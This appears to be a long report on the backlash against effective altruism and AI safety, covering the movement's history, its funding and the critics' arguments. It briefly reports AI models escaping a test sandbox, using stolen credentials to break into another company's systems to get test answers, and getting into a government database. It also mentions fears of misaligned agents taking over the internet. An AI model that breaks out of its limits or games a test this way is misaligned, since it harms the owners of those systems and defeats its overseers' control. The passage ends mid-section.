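# The backlash against effective altruism and AI safety: causes, measured trends and organised campaigns

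## Effective altruism, AI safety and the events that made them targets

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement of people who use evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good with their money and time. AI safety is research and advocacy aimed at preventing serious harm from artificial intelligence, including the loss of human control over it. Effective altruists have funded and staffed much of this work, though many people in AI safety have no connection to the movement. Hostility towards both has grown since the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, and in September 2026 US officials, investors and online influencers attacked them by name. Some of these critics are clearly giving their own views, while others work for companies or political groups with a financial interest in how governments regulate AI. People on each side accuse the other of running a paid campaign.

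### The movement and its causes

Forlini's *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (2026) traces effective altruism to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can. Its members pledge at least 10% of their income to the charities they judge most effective. It had 23 members at its launch and 11,539 by 2026. In 2011, Giving What We Can and its sister group, 80,000 Hours, which gave career advice, voted to name their planned umbrella body the Centre for Effective Altruism. The centre dates from 2012. According to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), the centre supports the movement but doesn't direct it, and the movement has no leader or spokesperson.

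Much of effective altruism's thinking goes back to Peter Singer, an Australian philosopher who argued in 1972 that a stranger's child ten thousand miles away has the same claim on a person's help as a neighbour's child, because distance makes no moral difference. Effective altruists also ask which problem to work on, a question most donors skip. They often compare problems by importance (how much good a solution would do), tractability (how much of the problem extra money or work would solve) and neglectedness (how little other people already spend on it). Malaria ranks high because it kills a great many children and a bed net costs a few dollars. The suffering of farm animals also ranks high, mostly because so few donors give money to reduce it.

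Effective altruism's main causes have become global health and poverty, animal welfare, and preventing catastrophes that could kill much of humanity. Six grantmakers aligned with the movement gave out $1.25 billion in 2025, according to a Compact essay hostile to effective altruism. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told eNCA that global health and development has for many years received much more money than AI, and that it would be false to say "EA is AI safety". Robinson has an obvious reason to emphasise global health during the backlash, but grant records can settle whether he is right about the funding.

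Some effective altruists are also longtermists, who regard protecting future generations as a leading moral priority. They argue that future people matter as much as people alive now, that there could be vastly more of them, and that what we do today can affect whether and how they live.

To see how much difference this makes, suppose that a $10 million grant lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million. Counting only the eight billion people alive today, the grant saves 8,000 lives on average, at $1,250 each. If we also count a trillion future people who would never exist if humanity died out, it saves about a million lives, at roughly $10 each. Nobody can measure a one-in-a-million change in the odds of extinction, which is one reason the argument divides people. But the first figure doesn't depend on longtermism, and a person can worry about AI simply because it might kill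 people who are already alive.

### AI safety, with and without effective altruism

AI safety began separately from effective altruism. The Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute were both working on the dangers of advanced AI before Giving What We Can existed, and their circles began to mix with the charity donors only in the late 2000s. Other people came to AI safety through working on the technology. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, started out as a biologist and moved into AI in 2014, hoping to speed up medicine. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) dates his work on AI's risks to 2016, five years before he co-founded Anthropic.

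AI safety covers several worries. One is misuse, for instance by someone who wants help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Another is misalignment. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes this as the risk that a system's goals or behaviour diverge from what its developers intended, perhaps in ways that show up only once the system has more autonomy. A third is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over designing their successors and each generation arrives faster than people can study the last.

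These worries were fairly abstract until recently. In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment during a cybersecurity test, reached the open internet through a previously unknown vulnerability, and used stolen credentials to get into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, in search of the test's answers. Anthropic announced that its own models had also gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during testing. The two announcements came about a week apart.

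The term "AI safety" describes a concern shared by people who disagree widely about policy. Senator Bernie Sanders has pushed to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI infeasible and undesirable, but wants companies to go slower. Many researchers would rather work on the technical problem and leave the politics to others.

Effective altruism became involved in AI mostly through early funding and staff. The grantmaker Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, grew out of the same charity-evaluation circles as effective altruism and gets most of its funds from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). The grant came with a seat on OpenAI's board for Holden Karnofsky, who then ran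 Open Philanthropy. Forlini reports that many effective altruists took jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind because they believed AI could do enormous good but also had a good chance of destroying humanity unless someone found a way to keep it obedient to human values.

Anthropic has the most complicated ties to effective altruism. Scribner notes that Time magazine found deep ties to the movement among the company's early staff and funders, although neither Dario Amodei nor his sister Daniela, the company's president, has identified as an effective altruist. Daniela Amodei is married to Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic. FTX invested about $500 million in the company before the exchange collapsed. Anthropic may soon become a large source of philanthropic money itself. Puel (2026), in *Qu’est-ce que l’altruisme efficace ?*, cites a TechCrunch estimate that the company, which recently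 listed its shares, could direct up to $156 billion to philanthropy. If much of that went to AI safety, Robinson's point about global health would need revising. Puel also sees a reference to longtermism in the name of Anthropic's governing body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but a similar name is weak evidence of a connection.

Effective altruism and AI safety do overlap, but the overlap is a poor explanation of who worries about AI today. In late July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that becomes necessary. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's, Shengjia Zhao, along with Amodei and the head of AI safety at Google DeepMind, Anca Dragan. Some of the signatories are surely effective altruists,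 but one philosophical movement is unlikely to explain agreement among so many employees of companies that compete bitterly. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher who spoke to eNCA at an effective altruism conference, said that without the movement's pioneers nobody would take the issue very seriously even now. That may be too generous, since the field had separate beginnings, but effective altruists did fund the work when few others would.

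Officials and journalists now often call people or groups "EA-linked", but this label is also imprecise because the movement keeps no membership list. It can mean that someone took the 10% pledge, accepted a grant from Coefficient Giving, went to a conference once, or married someone with such a tie. A reporter can truthfully describe Dario Amodei as a key figure in the movement's early days even if he truthfully says he never joined.

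### Three events

In 2012 MacAskill met a physics student named Sam Bankman-Fried and persuaded him to seek a large income and give it away, according to New Humanist. Bankman-Fried built FTX, and his fortune peaked at an estimated $26.5 billion. He gave a lot of it to effective altruist causes and spent some on politics. A committee he set up spent $11 million supporting Carrick Flynn, a congressional candidate in Oregon who had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022), published less than a month before FTX collapsed, quoted one constituent who called Flynn "Mr. Creepy Funds" and mentioned another who took him for a Russian bot. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and the movement lost a major funder. A year later, a jury convicted Bankman-Fried, the movement's best-known figure, of fraud.

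The second event that made effective altruism a target was the dismissal of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. The board said he had not been consistently candid with the directors. Nearly all the staff threatened to quit, and within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. Two of them, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism, and some investors blamed the dismissal on those ties. Vinod Khosla, an early backer of OpenAI, wrote in The Information that effective altruism was the directors' "religion" and that its misapplication could have set back the benefits of AI. The evidence for this explanation is thin. Emmett Shear, whom the board appointed interim chief, said it had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. In March 2024 the law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the affair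 for the new board, attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust. Toner later complained that Altman had given the directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, among other things, so safety played at least some part in the dispute.

On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and explained why on X. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade, and that this was not a marketing stunt. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, reported that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. He also said that he had not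 seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but feared that a company under pressure to race would start cutting corners. Former colleagues backed him publicly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10%, in a reply that appears in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports what the heads of the companies said that same week. At 10 a.m. Eastern time on Saturday 12 September, Amodei published an essay arguing that AI companies had to slow down. An hour later, Elon Musk, who heads the rival developer SpaceXAI, wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m., and that evening Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct and said that the details needed work.

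Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for the change of heart. AI had begun to speed up AI development, and the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a group of misaligned agents would do. He feared that a more capable group might take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. By pacing, he means that companies take enough time to make each model safe and that outsiders check, not that development halts. He proposed to begin with independent evaluators who would work inside each company with access much like an employee's. Common safety standards and limits on speed among companies in democratic countries would come next, followed by some agreement with authoritarian governments, above all China. Anthropic committed to the evaluators at once. Altman said that OpenAI would do the same (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). By November,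 Anthropic had evaluators at work.

Within days of the essay, the US Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". By then, the September 2026 wave of posts attacking AI safety advocates, which followed Coxon's resignation, was well under way.

### Organic, organised, paid and fake

*Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) asks whether the backlash was earnest scepticism or a coordinated campaign with ties to the AI industry. Johnston runs a group that monitors AI companies, so he is a party to the dispute, but his question is reasonable. The two explanations can overlap, however. Johnston found industry-backed political groups posting heavily alongside commentators with no known connection to the industry, and a single campaign can use both.

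In this report, criticism is organic when people voice it without direction or payment. Messages are coordinated when people send them as part of a shared plan, whether open or hidden, and inauthentic when they hide who is speaking or who is paying. Coordination and inauthenticity can occur separately. A church that asks its members to write to their senator is coordinating them without being inauthentic, while one person who argues under two names is inauthentic but is hardly running a campaign. Astroturfing, named after a brand of artificial grass, means making an organised campaign look like spontaneous public opinion.

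A five-step scale sorts the cases better than a choice between real and fake. The examples are invented, and all use the same message, that effective altruists spend too much on AI and too little on the poor.

1. Independent criticism. A schoolteacher in Ohio reads about FTX, looks up where the movement's money goes, and posts her complaint. Nobody asked her to.
2. Amplification by interested parties. An investor who owns shares in several AI companies comes across the teacher's post, likes it, and passes it on to two million followers.
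3. Open organised campaigning. A trade association of AI companies runs a month of advertisements with the same complaint, and puts its own name at the bottom of each one.
4. Undisclosed payment. A public relations firm pays a man who makes cooking videos $1,500 to work the complaint into his next one. He does not mention the fee.
5. Fake identities. The firm's employees open forty accounts under invented names, pose as worried parents, and post the complaint from all of them. These are sockpuppet accounts: someone with a concealed interest runs each of them under a false identity.

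The teacher's post is organic and stays so after the investor shares it, but its audience is no longer organic, because two million people saw it as a result of someone's stake in the outcome. The trade association is the first example of coordination, and it hides nothing. The cooking videos are the first to involve concealment, and the firm is astroturfing if it wants viewers to think that many ordinary people came to the same view unprompted. Some cases are harder to place, such as a private chat group whose unpaid members agree to post the same line at the same hour under their own names. They hide only their plan, so the case belongs somewhere between the advertisements and the cooking videos.

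Whether effective altruists spend too much on AI depends on their grants and on what one thinks the grants should achieve, regardless of whether the critic is the teacher or a sockpuppet. Nor does payment show that the speaker is lying. The man with the cooking videos may have held the opinion for years and been glad to be paid for it. The viewer's grievance is that he thought he was hearing a disinterested stranger, and so gave the opinion more weight than he otherwise would have.

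An AI safety charity that secretly pays a video-maker is in the same position as the public relations firm, however good its cause. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, calls Coxon's resignation part of an orchestrated media strategy but grants that Coxon's fear seems heartfelt, and both could be true.

The steps also call for different evidence. Payment leaves contracts, invoices and offers, which a recipient who objects can publish. Fake accounts leave stolen photographs and shared registration details. Timing is much weaker evidence, because people can act alike without a plan if they are reacting to the same thing. When 100 million people see the same alarming posts overnight, thousands of them will write similar replies that week without anyone organising them.

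## What the critics say and how defenders answer

Most of the arguments that officials and influencers used against effective altruism in September 2026 were already years old, which matters for judging how far anyone manufactured the backlash. The AI industry's first large super PAC, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025. A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate that spending with candidates. A group like Leading the Future can pay to spread an argument, but it can't have invented one that people were making ten years before it launched.

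The critics fall into four groups that share little besides their opposition to the movement. Left-wing and academic writers distrust its donors and their philosophy. Technology investors want AI developed faster. National conservatives object to a morality that gives fellow citizens no priority over foreigners. The fourth group fears AI as much as effective altruists do, but thinks the movement is too friendly with the companies building it.

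### Rich donors and their priorities

The left-wing objection is the oldest. In August 2015 the American socialist magazine Jacobin ran an essay that faulted effective altruism for ignoring solidarity and political organising. *Against 'Effective Altruism'* (Crary, 2021) made the case in the journal Radical Philosophy, after academics had been debating it for six years. Critics argue that poverty has political causes, such as trade rules, debt and weak labour laws, and that a donor who buys bed nets treats the symptom but leaves in place the arrangements that made him rich. They say measurement adds to the bias towards such donations, because a trial can count the children that nets save but can't measure the value of a trade union. *Capitalism, power and epistemology*, an essay on the movement's own forum, goes further and argues that if people at elite institutions in rich countries can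 only rank solutions that fit within capitalism, they have no grounds for saying that they found the most effective one.

Defenders point to the lives saved by charities such as those that distribute bed nets. GiveWell, the movement's best-known charity evaluator, has directed $1.4 billion to charities that it expects to save more than 340,000 lives, or about $4,100 a life. *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it* (Singer, 2026) contrasts this with the Trump administration's cuts to foreign aid. The estimate comes from GiveWell's own models, but it would have to be very wrong for the nets not to be a bargain. Effective altruists also fund some political work. *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* (Olvera, 2026) points out that Coefficient Giving was the first big funder of the YIMBY ("yes in my back yard") movement, which campaigns for laws that let builders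 put up more homes. Left-wing critics would have picked another campaign, but the grants show that effective altruists' method can lead them to support changing a law.

None of this answers the complaint that a few very rich people decide which problems count, and that the people affected can't vote them out. That is true of all large philanthropy, but effective altruism is especially vulnerable to the complaint because so much of its money comes from one couple, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026) overstates the case when it says that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified hoarding wealth. The movement asks people to give their money away, and some of the Valley's richest investors are its fiercest opponents. "Earning to give", the advice that sent Sam Bankman-Fried into finance, is easier to criticise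 because it gave ambitious people a moral reason to take the most lucrative job on offer. 80,000 Hours no longer recommends it.

Critics have good documents to support the charge of hypocrisy. In October 2022 Mollie Gleiberman, a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, asked the Centre for Effective Altruism whether it had bought Wytham Abbey, a manor house outside Oxford. According to Gleiberman (2023), *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’*, the centre asked why she wanted to know and then stopped replying. She got the price, £14,854,000, from the land registry. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had granted about $22.8 million for the purchase and renovation. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, compares the movement's leaders to televangelists and, citing a whistleblower, reports that William MacAskill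 had up to $10 million to promote a book in 2022 while telling television viewers that he gave away half his income.

Both can be true, and a conference venue may even save money over the years, but the centre's parent body put the abbey up for sale in 2024. By then Ben Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, had conceded that frugality no longer proved that effective altruists were sincere.

Jacob Davis also criticises the movement's spending in Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026). Davis accepts that bed nets are a good buy but complains that the movement has mostly stopped buying them. Of the roughly $840 million in grants that Coefficient Giving made in 2025, nearly $490 million went to long-term and existential risk, overwhelmingly AI safety, and about $150 million went to global health and development. Davis argues that AI safety fails the movement's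 own tests. It isn't tractable, because nobody has a reliable technical plan for safe AI, and it isn't neglected, because Anthropic went public at a value of about $1.5 trillion. Davis says the grants instead produce a steady supply of conferences, think tanks and fellowships for a self-selecting community.

These figures seem to conflict with Zachary Robinson's statement that global health gets much more money than AI. In 2025 the movement's dominant grantmaker gave about three times as much to AI as to global health. Robinson was speaking of "many years" and of the whole movement, including people who give directly to GiveWell's charities, so he may be right about the total since 2009. But he also said in that interview, which eNCA republished from the news agency AFP, that AI safety now gets the most emphasis, and the largest funder's grants support that.

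Davis's point about neglect is much weaker. Anthropic's share price measures what investors expect to earn from AI, not how much anyone spends on making it safe. The point about tractability has some force against technical research, but AI safety money also pays for outside testing and work on laws that slow development, which become more valuable if the technical problem looks hopeless.

The movement funds its own people, as every cause does; cancer charities, for example, pay cancer researchers. Self-funding becomes a problem when outsiders with better ideas can't get money, or when nobody independent checks the results. Davis's criticism is reasonable here because the field is small and insular. Gleiberman counted hundreds of organisations in the movement and found that many depended mainly on Open Philanthropy, either directly or through intermediaries.

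### Charity in front, AI behind

A more serious charge is that the movement presented itself to newcomers as being about charity while its core members focused on AI. Members made this charge before outsiders did. One member, Alasdair Pearce, wrote in 2015 that many people working on existential risk (threats that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects) saw the rest of effective altruism as a recruitment tool.

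Gleiberman's is the fullest investigation. She followed the movement's online spaces for four years without taking part, collected more than 12,000 documents, and analysed 4,836 of them, including 1,197 from three forums where members talk to each other. She concluded that effective altruism had carried two messages from the start. The public heard about global poverty and Peter Singer. Committed members discussed AI, extinction and transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. The same vocabulary served for both, so that a newcomer could move from one to the other without noticing a break:

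| Phrase | What the public understood | What committed members meant |
|---|---|---|
| Impartiality | People matter equally wherever they live | People matter equally whenever they live |
| Openness to odd ideas | Deworming pills may do more for schooling than books | Preventing extinction may do more good than ending poverty |
| Evidence and reason | Randomised trials | Estimates that start from a person's own judgement of the odds |
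| Who the donations help | Poor people in poor countries | Members who work on AI and other long-term risks |

In 2018 the Centre for Effective Altruism described its outreach as a funnel, with a wide audience at the top and a small core at the bottom. Gleiberman also found people discussing the tactic openly. In 2011 a leader of Giving What We Can, writing as Utilitymonster, told a high-school student that the careers group should "talk about lives saved with their public face" and let committed members hear about existential risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, wrote in 2013 that the rest of effective altruism mattered only for bringing people to "the actual plot". The blogger Scott Alexander wrote in 2015 that even supporters of AI charities agreed "we should be kind of quiet about it in public-facing spaces". In 2018 Jonas Vollmer said that his fundraising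 group prioritised long-term causes but found it much easier to raise money for poverty charities. Vollmer's remark is the most uncomfortable because it concerns donors. It doesn't show, however, that anyone's gift to the poor went to another cause.

The history also supports Gleiberman on how early the interest in extinction began. By 2004, Toby Ord was already working with Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who did most to define existential risk. Ord was a researcher at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute when he thought of Giving What We Can in 2007. Many journalists in 2022 were therefore wrong to assume that Silicon Valley donors had added the interest in extinction later.

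Defenders have decent replies, however. Anyone could read these forums, and MacAskill wrote on one of them in 2012 that new members tended to start with poverty or animals and then often found the arguments about existential risk convincing. 80,000 Hours has put AI at the top of its published list of problems since 2016. Many people did change their minds in that order. One member recalled in 2022 that the change had taken several years and that he "never felt duped". Nadav Brandes, the genetics researcher, told AFP that the focus on AI had put him off at first and that he was "totally wrong about it". Outsiders cannot distinguish people who reasoned their way to a new view from people whom others led there.

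Gleiberman's method also limits what she can claim. She prioritised posts by leaders and posts about outreach, and she interviewed nobody. This approach suits finding remarks like Alexander's better than measuring how many members agreed with them. Many members disagreed. In 2017 the blogger Ozy Brennan told fellow members to stop being clever and name whatever cause they thought best, and a 2019 guide warned organisers to mention AI early so that nobody would feel they had walked into a "bait and switch".

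Gleiberman writes that she has no doubt everyone in the movement sincerely believes they are doing good. Some of those who use her work are less careful. In Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch*, the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt writes that the founders planned from the start to mislead donors. As proof, she quotes MacAskill's 2012 line that "alleviating global poverty is dwarfed by existential risk mitigation". MacAskill wrote that this follows *if* one takes the arguments about existential risk seriously. Weiss-Blatt quotes that condition earlier in the article but omits it from her conclusion, which presents his conditional claim as an admission.

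I think the fair verdict is narrower than Weiss-Blatt's and worse than the defenders would like.

Between about 2011 and 2016, several influential effective altruists advised others to talk about poverty first and say little about AI, and some people who joined in those years later felt tricked. But the movement did fund bed nets, and its interest in AI is now obvious to newcomers.

### Longtermism and TESCREAL

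Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, has attacked longtermism in print since about 2020. The main objection is that future people are so numerous that their interests outweigh everyone else's. If we count a trillion future people, the $10 million grant discussed earlier saves about a million lives by lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million. The same money spent on bed nets, at $5,500 a life, saves about 1,800. But if the grant lowers the risk by only one in a billion, it saves about 1,000, fewer than the nets. Nobody can tell a one-in-a-million effect from a one-in-a-billion effect, so the result may just reflect the guess that went into it.

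Many people in AI safety reply that their case doesn't depend on future people. Alexander argued in 2022 that anyone under 50 should worry about AI killing them personally. The arithmetic partly supports this reply, since the grant would still save 8,000 living people on average, more than the nets would. Gleiberman finds it suspicious that leaders can swap one argument for the other while the grants stay the same. MacAskill's answer, in a comment she quotes, was that different arguments suit different people and that members should promote several, so long as they believe them. That seems reasonable, but both arguments depend mostly on a guess about the size of the grant's effect, which is equally hard to check in either case.

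A broader attack came in 2023, when Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined the word TESCREAL. The letters stand for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalist ideology, effective altruism and longtermism, according to *TESCREAL*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded. Extropians were transhumanists of the 1990s who hoped for unlimited growth and self-improvement. Singularitarians expect a superhuman AI to transform the world, and cosmists want minds to spread through the universe. The rationalists are an online community that grew up around Yudkowsky's essays on clear thinking.

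Gebru and Torres argue that this bundle of ideas motivates much of the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly everything people can. They trace the ideas to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century, and say that racism, ableism and other attitudes of the eugenicists persist among the people building AGI. They also say that the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps the builders avoid accountability. They want researchers to build AI systems for defined tasks, because it is possible to write proper safety tests for such systems.

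There is some evidence for the lineage critics trace from eugenics through transhumanism to effective altruism. Several early effective altruists came out of transhumanist groups, and in January 2023 Bostrom apologised for a racist email from 1996. But an idea's origin doesn't determine whether it is true. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson were eugenicists who built much of modern statistics, and researchers across the political spectrum still use correlation coefficients. The acronym TESCREAL also groups bitter opponents together. Yudkowsky wants governments to stop AGI, while others it covers want to build it quickly. It also covers effective altruists who give a tenth of their salary to malaria charities and may never have heard of cosmism, one of the ideologies it names.

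Gebru and Torres are more convincing about responsibility, because people who feared AGI helped make it a serious goal, and some of them funded OpenAI. Gebru and Torres also recommend building narrow systems that people can test, which is close to what many AI safety advocates now want.

The other common complaint from this side is that the field neglects present harms. In the satire *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, Greenwood (2026) imagines a country that ignores drones hitting passenger jets and pays eccentric graduates to study whether superintelligent dogs might grow thumbs and fly drones at people. Greenwood writes that Americans worry about jobs, data centres and scams, while the best-funded experts talk about extinction and go to the same parties as the employees they should be checking. Greenwood exaggerates the contrast, because OpenAI's models had broken into another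 company's systems two months earlier, so misbehaving AI was already a present harm. Independent testing would help with both kinds of problem. The criticism is still partly fair, because a field can care about both and hire hardly anyone who understands fraud or labour law.

### Accelerationists and technology investors

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began in 2022 as a handful of pseudonymous posts, and its name parodied effective altruism. Accelerationists believe AI should arrive as fast as possible, with little or no regulation. The best-known of the early writers called himself Beff Jezos, and in December 2023 Forbes identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had founded a computing company. The founders base their theory on physics. They argue that life and markets are systems that capture energy and grow more complex, that intelligence speeds this up, and that trying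 to stop it is futile and wrong. In *Effective obfuscation*, White (2023) writes that the phrase entered the mainstream with the upheaval at OpenAI in November 2023.

By then the idea had a wealthy backer in Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests heavily in AI. He published the essay *Why AI Will Save the World* in June 2023 and *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that October. In the manifesto he lists "existential risk" among the names of what he describes as a sixty-year campaign to demoralise society, and he includes Beff Jezos among the patron saints of techno-optimism. Most of what investors have since said against AI safety appears in one of these two texts.

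Andreessen first argues that the fear of AI killing people is mistaken, because AI is code that people own and run. It didn't evolve to fight for survival, he says, so it has no reason to want anybody dead. This argument seemed stronger in 2023 than it does now. A system can do harm by pursuing a mundane goal in a way its owners didn't expect. The models that broke into Hugging Face were trying to get the answers to a test, which required no will to live. Singer adds a later case, in which OpenAI agents got into the Australian government's Medicare database.

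Stealing test answers is far from killing everyone, though, and accelerationists can fairly ask how one would lead to the other. Olvera writes that many effective altruists, including some who work on AI safety, don't believe that AI will kill us all. The July incidents disprove the claim that AI can't act against its makers' wishes, but they don't establish how likely extinction is.

The second argument is that delay kills. If AI will cure diseases, then people it would have saved die during every year of caution, and the manifesto calls such deaths "a form of murder". Suppose, generously, that AI would one day prevent all of the roughly 60 million deaths each year. A one-year delay would then mean 60 million more deaths, or 0.75% of the people now alive, so it is worth it if it lowers the chance of AI killing everyone by more than 0.75 percentage points. If AI would prevent only a tenth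 of deaths, the threshold falls to 0.075 points. Someone like Evan Hubinger, who puts the chance above 10%, should accept a pause even if it removes only a small part of the danger, while Andreessen, who puts the chance at roughly zero, should never accept one. The two sides could agree about the value of human life and still disagree about a pause, because they disagree about the odds and about whether a pause would lower them. Many accelerationists think a pause would just give China the lead.

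Their third argument, that regulation would entrench the leading laboratories, has lasted best. Andreessen borrowed the economist Bruce Yandle's story of Baptists and bootleggers, in which Baptists supported bans on Sunday drinking because they thought it sinful, and bootleggers supported them because they sold the illegal drink. In his version, the Baptists sincerely fear an AI catastrophe, while the bootleggers are chief executives who want the government to license them and shut out everyone else. Sam Altman had asked the US Senate for a licensing agency a few weeks before Andreessen's essay appeared. According to *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?* (Futrelle, 2026), David Sacks, the investor who became President Trump's adviser on AI, has made the same charge against Anthropic for years. Weiss-Blatt objects on similar grounds to strict licences and to limits on open models, which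 anyone can download and modify.

The claim that safety rules favour leading AI companies over start-ups does not fit neatly with the record of actual bills. California's SB 1047, the best-known AI safety bill of 2024, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it would have exempted nearly every start-up. OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz both opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. OpenAI's opposition suggests that it did not expect to benefit from the bill. The worry applies better to the pacing plan of September 2026, under which the leading companies would accept common limits on their speed. Competitors who agree to slow down together look much like a cartel, whatever their motives. Greenwood, who has no sympathy for Andreessen's politics, makes the same complaint. Answering it would require a government or some other outside body to oversee the agreement.

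All three arguments were in print about two years before Leading the Future existed. Andreessen Horowitz was one of the group's first large funders, so in this case the political money came from people who already held the view. Andreessen's investments give him an obvious reason to want light regulation, but that doesn't make the point about licensing wrong.

### National conservatives

In *Bleak House* (1852), Charles Dickens criticised people who help distant strangers while neglecting their own families. His character Mrs Jellyby devotes herself to a settlement in Africa while her children go dirty and fall down the stairs. Modern national conservatives hold that we owe most to those nearest us. Vice-President JD Vance expressed this principle on Fox News in January 2025, saying that you love your family first, then your neighbours, your community and your fellow citizens, and after that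 the rest of the world. He was defending immigration policy and didn't mention effective altruism.

*The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings* (Sankar, 2026) says that effective altruists see no reason to put the United States before other countries, humanity before other species, or our own children before distant generations. Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells AI software to the US military, published the essay in The Free Press on 14 September 2026, six days after Jacob Coxon resigned. He mentions shrimp welfare as an urgent priority of the movement. A memo that circulated in the White House used the same example, accusing effective altruists of putting shrimp over families. Sankar also compares people who warn about AI to Lenin's vanguard, a small group that claims special insight into the future and the right to make everyone else obey.

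Some of this describes the philosophy accurately. Singer gives distant strangers the same weight as neighbours, and longtermists do the same for future people. Donors in the movement pay for work on shrimp, such as equipment that stuns them before slaughter. Robinson told AFP that the movement's ideas are "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes".

But giving people equal weight is different from ranking foreigners above citizens. The money goes abroad because it buys more there. The New Atlantis' *Shouldn’t charity serve the needs of recipients, not givers?* cites GiveWell's estimate that malaria nets save a life for about $5,500. When the US Department of Transportation evaluates a safety rule, it will accept a cost of more than $13 million for each American life saved. That is an upper limit, and there must be cheaper ways to save Americans. Even at $1 million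 each, though, a donor would have to value a fellow citizen about 180 times as much as a child in Malawi to justify keeping the money at home. Some people do hold that view, but most who believe in putting their own country first probably don't value their fellow citizens that much more.

The sums are also modest. The American Cancer Society raised $658 million in a year when the Against Malaria Foundation raised $58 million. Coefficient Giving's 2025 grants outside long-term risk and global health came to about $200 million, which had to cover housing, scientific research and all animals, including shrimp. Singer replies to the memo that the movement asks only how to do the most good with the resources we have. This slightly sidesteps the criticism, since the movement's answer does include helping shrimp.

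Cost estimates can't settle one remaining disagreement. Many decent people believe that they owe more to their own children and country than to strangers. They can also hold that a government has a duty to its citizens that a private donor doesn't, because it spends their taxes. An effective altruist can accept all of this and still give a tenth of their income to buy bed nets.

Sankar's conclusion about AI doesn't follow. An AI that could kill everybody would kill Americans too, so a nationalist who took the danger seriously would have as much reason to prevent it as Singer has. The comparison with Lenin is a separate argument, about unelected people making decisions for everyone. That argument applies just as well to the executives building AI, and left-wing critics of billionaire donors had been making it for a decade.

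The moral principle is ancient, but prominent conservatives have used it against effective altruism mostly since August 2025. Futrelle quotes the Breitbart columnist John Nolte, who accused the movement of a "sinister globalist goal" in May 2026, and reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was calling it "defective altruism" earlier that year, during a contract dispute with Anthropic. This timing is more consistent with a campaign than the timing of the left-wing or accelerationist arguments is. It is also consistent with a simpler explanation, that conservatives began to attack effective altruism once it got in the way of a government they supported.

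### Critics who fear AI themselves

In August 2022 Scott Alexander, who is sympathetic to the movement, asked readers to imagine oil companies and environmental activists as one friendly community, whose members went to each other's parties and changed jobs between Exxon and Greenpeace. AI safety advocates and AI companies did have that kind of relationship, and Alexander thought there were reasons for it. Others now see it as the movement's central failing.

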